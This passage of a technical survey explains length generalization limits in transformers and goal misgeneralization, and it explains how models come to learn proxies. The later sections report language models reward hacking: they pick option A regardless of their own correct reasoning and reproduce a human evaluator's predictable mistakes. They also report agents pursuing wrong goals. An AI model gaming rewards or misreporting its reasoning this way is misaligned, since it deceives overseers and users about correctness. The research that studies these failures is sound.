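A transformer splits its input into a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single digits, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its attention layers move information between positions. For each position, a layer computes a score for each of the others, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of what those positions contain. A layer may have several of these averaging operations, called heads. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The designers fix the number of layers, or depth, in advance.

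An average can have any number of terms, so one set of parameters defines a function on inputs of every length. But a weight that is large in a short input may be small in a long one. Suppose one position holds the right information and its score is 5 higher than the score of each of the other n − 1 positions. Its weight is 1/(1 + (n − 1)e⁻⁵), which is 91% for 16 positions but only 13% for 1,000.

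Attention takes no account of order, so most transformers add a position encoding to each token. In the simplest scheme, the model learns a separate list of numbers for each position. If no training input has more than 50 tokens, the numbers for position 51 never affect the training loss. Any values for them fit P equally well, so the problem is underspecified. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* by starting each short training input at a random place in a longer window, so that training uses every position. Some models have no entry for position 51 and cannot process the longer input, so the problem is misspecified on Q.

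### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

The parity task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It is unusually difficult because flipping any single symbol changes the answer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses this property to prove that a one-layer transformer, whatever its parameters, must get parity wrong beyond some length. The proof relies on a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of symbols whose flip would change the output, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity this number is n, but for any one-layer transformer it grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. One layer is enough for majority, the task of deciding whether more than half of the symbols are ones. A single flip changes that answer only when the count is almost tied, so the average sensitivity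 is about √n.

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that a single attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k symbols but not of k + 1, even with wider or more precise representations. A layer with eight heads could therefore compute parity perfectly on strings of eight symbols even though no setting of its parameters works for nine. As with the line fitted to y = |x|, the problem is realizable on P but misspecified on Q. More complicated processing after the attention layer can partly replace heads. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) shows that if this processing is a rational function (a ratio of polynomials), its degree multiplied by the number of heads must grow in proportion to the input length.

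Transformers with more layers can compute parity. Chiang and Cholak built one with two layers, the minimum, in 2022, but its position encodings depended on the total length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that uses ordinary attention and encodings that depend only on the position. So a fairly realistic transformer can compute parity at every length, but trained transformers consistently fail to compute it on strings longer than those they were trained on.

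Other tasks may need more layers as the input grows. Transformers that answer directly can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the length of the input. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) discusses two tasks that probably lie outside TC⁰, working out whether a nested logical formula is true and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Most complexity theorists believe these tasks lie outside the class, but nobody has proved it.

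### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer can go beyond this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, a method known as chain of thought. Each new token is added to the input for the next one, so the number of processing rounds grows with the length of the text it writes. With enough steps, a transformer can in principle simulate any computer program. For parity, Kraus and colleagues give a procedure that alternates between writing "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. For the string 1101, it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is the answer. At each step, the transformer only has to compare the number of words written with the number of ones and check which word came last.

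A transformer may be able to express a procedure but fail to learn it from short examples. Kraus and colleagues prove that, under an idealized model of training, chain of thought with a fixed set of symbols extends reliably to longer inputs only for problems already in TC⁰. The obstacles are copying long strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. To overcome them, they give every memory location its own label and record each change of value, so that the transformer can work out the current value by comparing counts. If the supply of labels grows with the problem, the guarantee covers every computable problem. In experiments with parity, logical formulas and rearrangements, transformers trained from scratch could not extend their reasoning to longer inputs, but labels and change records improved the results.

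A transformer can take extra steps without writing them out as text. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder inputs, and reports better results on long inputs than the baseline methods.

### Two algorithms for sorting

In the clearest known example of a selection failure, the hypothesis class contains a solution that works at all lengths, and the random starting weights determine whether training finds it. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to sort 16 different whole numbers drawn at random from a range such as 1 to 256. They left out position encodings, which removes one possible cause of failure. Their reason was that any encoding of absolute position prevents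 a model from handling longer inputs. That claim is too strong, because numbering positions from a random starting point can help models with such encodings handle longer inputs.

The trained copies sorted lists of 16 perfectly. When Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the second attention layer, some copies still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of others fell to almost zero. Evidently some copies had learned to sort with one attention layer and others with two. Only the two-layer algorithm also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly.

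To extend a sorted list, a model must find the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. The one-layer algorithm spreads its attention over several candidates, and later processing picks one of them. This works when the numbers are well spaced. The average gap is about 15 (257/17) for 16 numbers between 1 and 256, but only about 2 for 128 numbers. At that length, the one-layer algorithm gives substantial weight to about nine candidates at a time. In the two-layer algorithm, the first layer specializes in small gaps. It also seems to give the second layer an upper limit on where the next number lies, which narrows the search.

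The one-layer algorithm already fails at short lengths when the input is a scrambled run of consecutive integers. Random lists almost never take this form, since there are about 10²⁵ ways to choose 16 numbers from 256 and only 241 of them are consecutive runs. Training used about 250 million lists, so neither more training data nor a large held-out set would expose the fault. A stress test on short consecutive runs exposes it immediately.

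Gatmiry and colleagues could also control which algorithm the model learned by changing the size of its initial weights. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 0.010, 26% of 100 copies learned the two-layer algorithm. Raising the second layer's starting size to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. The architecture and training data were the same in every case, so the failure cannot be due to misspecification.

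Widening the model made the faulty solution more common. Every copy used both layers when each token was represented by 32 numbers, but none did when it was represented by 80. Adding a second head to each layer improved accuracy, and every such model generalized to long lists, whether or not it used its second layer.

Training on longer lists only partly solves the problem. Models trained on lists of 64 could sort consecutive integers even with one layer. But large gaps are rare in such lists, and the largest gap the models could handle shrank as the training lists got longer.

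The pattern reverses when the task is to find the smallest number in a list. Two-layer solutions do worse on long lists because they do poorly when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. One-layer solutions do better in those cases but worse with duplicates. Simplicity bias would therefore help with finding a minimum but hurt sorting.

Training choices also matter in language modelling. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tested models on texts longer than their training texts. With weight decay, which seemed to help in the grokking experiments, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps, and the score on a benchmark of long-text tasks was 55% higher. Dropout greatly reduced the decline.

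### Predicting which tasks extend to longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose a rule for predicting success. It uses RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Each line translates into at most one layer, and loops are not allowed. According to their conjecture, a transformer is likely to extend to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

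- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- The solution is simple enough to write in RASP-L.
- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and fails elsewhere.

The first condition rules out misspecification, while the other two make a selection failure less likely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data, much as the two-part code favours short rules.

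The conjecture fits many experiments. A transformer that learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 tokens was nearly perfect at 100. Transformers also generalize well to longer inputs when finding the most common item, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols. They generalize poorly on addition, parity and copying strings with repeats, for which no RASP-L programs are known in the usual formats. Zhou and colleagues changed the format of the inputs and intermediate steps so that short programs existed for parity and addition. Transformers trained from scratch then showed strong length generalization on these two tasks for the first time. The conjecture doesn't predict how reliably training finds the right program. Sorting meets its conditions, but Gatmiry and colleagues still found many trained transformers that failed at it on longer inputs.

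Huang and colleagues turned part of the conjecture into a theorem. They use a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier positions that have some property and then compare the counts. For example, a program for majority counts the ones and the zeros and checks which count is larger. The theorem concerns an idealized learner that is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2. From the transformers that fit all these outputs, it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity penalty. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, the transformer the learner picks is correct on inputs up to length n, once n is large enough.

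In the proof, if a correct program exists, the penalty limits the learner to a finite list of algorithms. Every wrong algorithm on the list makes its first mistake at some finite input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include all of these first mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

Parity, addition and copying arbitrary strings have no C-RASP program. Copying has none because, for a long input with N symbols in each half, a correct copy depends on all N symbols in the first half. In a transformer that meets the theorem's conditions, the second half can depend on the first only through a summary whose size grows with log N.

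Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on those 13 languages and failed on the other four. One of the four only requires checking whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b", which is easy for recurrent networks. The match is impressive, but the researchers searched for training settings that worked up to length 100. The results therefore show that transformers can generalize to longer strings on these tasks with some training procedure, not that they do so reliably with ordinary training.

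### How long must the training inputs be?

The theorem shows that some finite training length is enough for a transformer to succeed on longer inputs, but it doesn't give that length. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) give the first estimates, for transformers with one or two layers, in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They show that for any long input there is a short one that produces nearly the same internal averages, for instance because it contains each token in nearly the same proportion. Two transformers that agree on all short inputs must therefore nearly agree on long ones. The required training length increases with the size of the weights and the number of different tokens.

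Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. Such a program can accept exactly the strings that encode a whole-number solution to a given equation. It then differs from a program that rejects every string only if the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

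A bound does exist for transformers that round all their calculations to a fixed number of bits, but it grows exponentially with the number of bits. With 10 bits, for example, a one-layer transformer can check whether a string contains at least 1,024 copies of the letter "a". On strings shorter than 1,024 characters, it gives the same output as a transformer that always outputs "no".

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, use bounds of this kind to explain an apparent counterexample. Parity restricted to strings with at most k ones has a C-RASP program for every k, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalize to longer strings. In experiments, they fail to do so even at k = 50. The upper bound on the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with k for this task, but only polynomially for checking whether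 a string contains more than k ones. An upper bound doesn't prove that training needs that many examples, though transformers did generalize to longer strings much better on the second task.

The number of training examples a transformer needs also depends on their length. One example is the task of deciding whether a string over a 15-letter alphabet contains all 15 letters. The answer is always "no" for strings of up to 14 letters, so no number of them can distinguish the true rule from one that always answers "no". About three in a million random strings of length 15 contain every letter, compared with 78% at length 60. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that, for fixed-precision transformers in general, no number of examples guarantees success below a threshold length, while just above it a modest increase in length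 can exponentially reduce the number required. In the paper's experiments on the 15-letter task, longer training strings substantially reduced the number needed for good accuracy on strings five times the training length.

### The volume of exact solutions

In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculate the share of parameter settings, within fixed limits, that give the right answer to a task on every input of length n. They study one-layer transformers that multiply attention scores by log n, which counteracts the dilution of attention in long inputs. The table compares this share with the accuracy of transformers trained on lengths up to 51 and tested at about ten times that length.

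| Task | Share of settings that are exactly right | Accuracy on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first symbol | Constant | 100% |
| Majority | Proportional to 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Return the symbol at a given position | Proportional to 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| Parity | Zero beyond a certain length | Not trained |

If these formulas already hold at such lengths, going from 51 to 510 symbols shrinks the share about 16-fold for majority and 1,000-fold for looking up a given position. A lookup solution picked at random from those that work at length 51 would have at most about a one in 1,000 chance of being exact at length 510. For lookup, the attention score must peak at exactly the requested position k, and small errors in the parameters are multiplied by k or k². Zhu and Chiang redesigned the model to stop the k² term from growing with the input. The share then shrank only as 1/n, and accuracy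 rose to 85.1%.

The measure is less reliable for comparing designs. Adding a wave-shaped position encoding to the majority model makes its share shrink much faster, as 1/(n³ log n), yet accuracy on long inputs was slightly higher, at 87.5%. Volume can therefore be only part of the explanation, as with networks' preference for colour over shape.

### How varied data change the algorithm

Changing the training data can also determine which of two algorithms a transformer learns when both fit the data equally well. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task in which a trigger token appears twice and the transformer must repeat the token that followed its first appearance. In the training sequences, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the token to be copied and the second trigger, so the token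 to be copied is always in the middle of the sequence. A transformer can learn to copy from the middle, or it can search for the earlier trigger and copy what follows, a mechanism known as an induction head. Both methods are perfectly accurate on the training distribution P, but only the induction head works when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

Kawata and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how varied the filler lengths are. For each length ℓ, they divide the share of training sequences with that filler length by ℓ, then divide the largest of these values by their sum. This ratio is 1 if the filler always has the same length, and about 0.14 if it is equally likely to have any length from 10 to 19. If the ratio is below a threshold, the transformer learns the induction head, and if it is above another threshold of similar size, the transformer fails on some sequences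 with fillers of unequal length. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible trigger tokens.

This happens because each filler length strengthens a different link between two positions, whereas every sequence with the same trigger strengthens the same link between the trigger's two appearances. Varying the filler length therefore spreads the signal for the shortcut across more links, and adding triggers does the same to the signal for the induction head. The proof covers a one-layer transformer after a single large step of gradient descent on each of its two sets of parameters. Experiments with ordinary training showed a similar transition.

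### Limits of expression and selection failures, task by task

| Task and design | Does the class contain a solution for the longer inputs? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, one layer | Not beyond some length | Misspecification |
| Parity, four layers | Yes, in principle | Selection |
| Logical formulas and long series of rearrangements, answered directly | Probably not | Misspecification, if the standard conjecture is true |
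| Addition and copying with repeats | Yes, at moderate lengths | Selection at those lengths |
| Sorting and finding a minimum | Yes | Selection |
| Looking up a given position | Yes | Selection |
| Copying after a trigger | Yes | Selection |
| Learned encodings for positions unused in training | Yes | Selection |

The verdict on parity in four-layer transformers rests on a construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues. Learned position encodings can take any values, including the ones in that construction. If every input starts at position 1, a wide and precise enough transformer with room for 150 symbols therefore has parameter settings that compute parity up to that length. These settings also fit the short training strings perfectly, so the architecture can fit the training data and still compute parity on longer strings. Training probably misses these settings because they are so sensitive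 to small parameter changes. Zhu and Chiang cite a finding by Hahn and Rofin that parity solutions become much sharper as inputs grow, so even smaller changes are enough to spoil them.

Why transformers fail to add longer numbers depends on how much longer the test numbers are. Addition has no C-RASP program, so the framework of Huang and colleagues implies that solutions for longer and longer numbers must keep growing in depth, weight size or precision, and that no single transformer of the kind they study can handle every length. But this limit doesn't explain failures just beyond the training length. Yang and colleagues describe experiments from 2021 in which models with up to three billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, have been able to generalize to 60 digits.

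## Why do trained agents competently pursue the wrong goal?

An agent can learn the wrong goal when pursuing it earns as much reward in training as pursuing the intended one. The difference appears only in new situations, where the agent still acts skilfully but pursues the wrong goal. In the best-known cases, the network could have learned the intended goal, but training selected the wrong one. In some recent experiments with language models, the wrong goal earned more reward than the intended one, so there was a structural conflict between the reward and the intended goal.

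In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Its return is the total reward it collects in one attempt, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. Here P is the distribution of levels or tasks in training, Q is the distribution the agent meets in use, and excess risk is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible.

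### Skilful behaviour, wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. The paper contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with every attempt. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow this partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it steered skilfully around the obstacles, followed the partner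 and was penalised repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its observations included its own past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to change its behaviour.

The reward in this example was correct throughout, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical case of misspecification, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. Such a system scores well on its flawed reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on a correct reward once the setting changes.

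### Two rewards with the same optimal policies

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the attempt. On these levels, a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end would have given the agent the same amount for the same behaviour.

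Let V_R(π) be the average return of policy π on P under reward R. If R and R′ assign the same reward to every step possible in the training levels, then V_R(π) = V_R′(π) for every policy π. Any policy that is optimal for one reward is therefore optimal for the other, and more data from P cannot distinguish the two rewards. They must agree even on possible steps the agent never tries. If they agree only on the steps it took, its experience fits both, but the optimal policies could differ, for example if only R′ gives a very large reward for opening a door the agent never opened.

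The argument doesn't require two goals to assign exactly the same rewards in training, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) therefore call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies there. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, and a second goal fits the training environment but diverges badly from the intended goal elsewhere, then the method may return an agent that pursues the second goal. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often, which depends on the inductive bias.

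An agent can also learn the wrong goal when pursuing it earns slightly less reward in training than pursuing the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy (the unintended goal) can lose a substantial amount of true reward there. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 2% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues only the proxy then loses at most 0.02 on P, so it belongs to the near-optimal set at a tolerance of 0.02. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy loses at least 0.5 on each, it loses at least 0.45 on Q.

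A correct reward also limits the possible diagnoses. If the class contains a policy that does as well as possible on every level, that policy is optimal on both P and Q. The misspecification and conflict gaps are then zero, so any loss on Q by an agent that is near-optimal on P is a selection gap.

### CoinRun, mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This happened with every random seed they report.

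The network could represent a policy that recognises and collects coins in unfamiliar places, so a limit of the hypothesis class does not explain the agents' failure. To see how consistent the failure was, Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the same architecture and training method, but placed the coin at random in a small share of levels. A share of 2% made the agents go for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten seeds. Agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

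This rules out a limit of the model class, but the particular agents that failed may never have developed a useful representation of the coin. In Shah and colleagues' replication, the original agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it seems to have hit coins only by accident. But Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not detect it would have. Either way, training could have produced a network that detects the coin and did not, which is still a selection failure.

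In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward doesn't indicate whether colour or shape matters, so we can't call this choice an error without knowing which the designer intended.

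In the keys-and-chests task, which has no such exact tie, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such proxies because they are simpler than the intended goal or offer more frequent feedback. The agent has more occasions to pick up a key than to open a chest, and each pickup makes a later reward more likely.

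### How many exceptions does training need?

A policy that ignores the coin loses at most 2% of its return when 2% of coins are out of place. Many researchers would consider that policy near-optimal, yet training moved the agent away from it.

Other tasks need more exceptions. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner of the maze, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, agents needed a share of about 10% to learn the intended goal in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third.

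Training can also include exceptions to the proxy that are too rare to matter. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and shields protect it from attack. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so they learned to favour shields. In 200-step episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields worthless, but the agents trained on short episodes kept collecting them at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The short episodes did contain evidence against the proxy, since only apples gave reward, but a policy that overvalued shields lost little reward in 25 steps.

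Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. A mouse that runs to the corner wherever the cheese is has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere, so training increasingly uses levels with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers prove that if a policy can observe the whole level and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, it loses at most ε on any mixture of levels from the same space.

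In practice, the method depends on finding the rare levels and estimating regret well. The strongest version, which was given the exact best return for each level, learned the intended goal in all three worlds, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished that goal from the wrong one. With a cruder estimate, the method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did. It also needs a correct reward on the rare levels, which designers may not have thought about.

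### Does the agent have a goal at all?

Some of Langosco and colleagues' results count against attributing a single goal to an agent. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, an actor following the critic's estimates would have stopped there, but the trained actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so neither had learned the goal of reaching the coin.

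Shah and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining goals through behaviour. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally. They also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough to teach it the task. This excludes cases in which no available policy could do the task, so a misspecified class cannot cause goal misgeneralization as they define it.

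Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. In the first, the agent heads for a target square but occasionally moves at random. In the second, it follows a fixed table of reactions to whatever is directly ahead. The first explanation fitted a path to the goal's old position far better, while the second fitted slightly better when the path came from a policy that had memorized one route and otherwise wandered. The researchers constructed these paths themselves instead of recording trained agents, and the calculation becomes impractical in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not specify how low the reward must be.

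*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides stronger evidence of goal-like behaviour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents were trained in two stages, with a different target in each. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it. If an agent had no consistent preferences, no ranking of the objects would predict its choices. They scored every object using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. They trained each agent with only one seed and used the same architecture for all of them. These agents relied more on shape than on colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem relied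 on colour, so the ranking of features doesn't carry over from one set-up to another.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that parts of a language model's attention layers, called "goal heads", can be used to produce a verbal description of what the model is about to do. The researchers located these heads using only code-generation tasks, but their method can also produce descriptions in ordinary conversation, which suggests a shared mechanism across tasks. However, the evidence from conversations consists of selected examples, and a plan for the next reply is much less than a lasting goal.

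The diagnosis of underspecification depends only on how policies perform on P and Q, so it holds even if describing policies as having goals is misleading. But whether the chosen policy has something like a goal matters for predicting what it will do in a third setting, and for how much harm it could do there.

### When the proxy earns more reward

An agent may also learn a proxy because pursuing it gets more reward in training than pursuing the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with rewards based on a human engineer's verdicts. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training, an agent that reproduces them gets more reward than one that reports the truth, and Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable agent will then reproduce them. The misspecified reward causes this structural conflict. If the engineer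 makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, an agent that reproduces the engineer's verdicts and one that reports the truth get the same reward in training, which may produce either.

A conflict can arise even with a flawless reward if the intended task is hard for the model. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on problems with shuffled options and compared them with models trained on shuffled options.

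One of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had 67% accuracy after training with shuffled options. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and had 26% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models kept solving the problems even though they were trained on the same biased data.

The two rules earn the same training reward only for a model that makes no mistakes. If a model can solve 67% of the problems, always choosing A raises its training reward by about 33 percentage points, so at any ordinary tolerance this is a structural conflict for that model. A model that solves nearly everything gains little from the shortcut, which may be why the larger Qwen models resisted it. Mishra and colleagues caution that size alone does not determine which models adopt the shortcut.

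The models often kept their mathematical ability. In one example, a model worked out that the answer was 2, which was option D, but then selected A. An AI judge found that Qwen2.5-3B reasoned its way to the right answer but chose a wrong option on 66% of the test problems. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave 19%. The habit of choosing A also appeared on unrelated questions. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A and never when it was option B. This is a single prompt, but the effect of swapping the options shows that the model chose by letter rather than content.

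Another 200 training steps with shuffled options repaired some models. Qwen2.5-3B almost stopped contradicting its own reasoning, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects.

Language models can also pick up an unintended rule without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten worked examples of asking the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluating an arithmetic expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both the rule "ask for whatever is missing" and the rule "always ask something first".

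### Spurious tool use

Language-model agents can search the web or run code, and developers often reward them only for the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent learns to call a tool for the right reason. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code helps. In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a tag imitating an entry in a web index. The agent could therefore learn to search either when it needed facts or when it saw the cue.

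The researchers then gave the agents math problems with and without the cue. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K consists of easier word problems.

| Cue | Test problems | Search rate with cue | Search rate without | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Web-index tag | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
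| Instruction to use answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| Instruction to use answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |

Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in agents trained without cues. In agents trained with cues, the web-index tag raised it by 39.2 points on GSM8K but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so a test that checked only final answers would have missed the extra searching.

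That small loss also makes it doubtful that this case is goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it, because their definition requires low reward in the new setting. The training reward did not penalize needless searches, so the designers' choice of reward is partly at fault. The answer-tag instruction is a clearer case, since it lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 points.

It took many exceptions to weaken the habit. With the answer-tag instruction, the extra searching on DeepMath fell from 21.7 points when the cue always accompanied factual questions to 11.7 points when it did so 80% of the time, and disappeared at 70%. CoinRun agents needed far fewer exceptions, but they trained for millions of steps, whereas these agents had 30 updates.

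Yang and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.5 for every tool call that an AI judge considered unnecessary. Search rates on the mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy held up. Why this worked is less clear, because the cue never appeared on a mathematics problem in training, so the penalty never applied directly to the behaviour that the test measures. The penalty may have discouraged searching in general. The reported results with the penalty cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the agents still searched when a factual question required it.

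The reverse experiment, which added cues suggesting Python to the mathematics problems, produced little needless use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, because accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions during training but hardly moved on mathematics problems. An agent that has not learned when a tool helps has no habit for the cue to trigger. Each condition had a single run, so differences of a few points may be due to the random seed.

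The meaning of the cue also mattered, so competence is only part of the explanation. When the researchers put the Python-like cues on the factual questions instead, those cues accompanied search as consistently as the web-index tag had, but they raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. The reward and the factual questions were the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from associations the model had formed before this training.

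## Does large-scale pretraining settle which solution a network learns?

Pretraining settles which solution a network learns only if the pretraining data contain cases that distinguish the candidate solutions and later training preserves what the network learned from those cases. Otherwise, pretraining may change which of the same candidates the network tends to learn, or leave the choice as open as before. Here P is the distribution of the fine-tuning data, not of the larger pretraining dataset.

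### Extra data, a new starting point, or no help

In Hanneke and Kpotufe's example, the label is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ equals x₁ on P but not on Q. This example can illustrate all three outcomes. Suppose the learner predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and adjusts both weights by gradient descent. Data from P determine only that the weights should sum to 1.

Pretraining can supply the missing data. If the pretraining examples have the same kind of label and include some in which x₁ and x₂ differ, only the weights (1, 0) fit both the pretraining data and the original training data.

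Pretraining can also change the weights from which fine-tuning starts. Since x₁ = x₂ throughout P, each step of fine-tuning changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A learner that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), with an excess squared error of 0.5 on Q. One that starts at (1, 0) stays there and has no excess error. One that starts at (0, 1) also stays there and has an excess error of 2, although it fits P as well as the other two.

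Pretraining can also leave the ambiguity unresolved. If x₁ and x₂ were also always equal in the pretraining data, a learner that began with both weights at zero still ends with both at 0.5.

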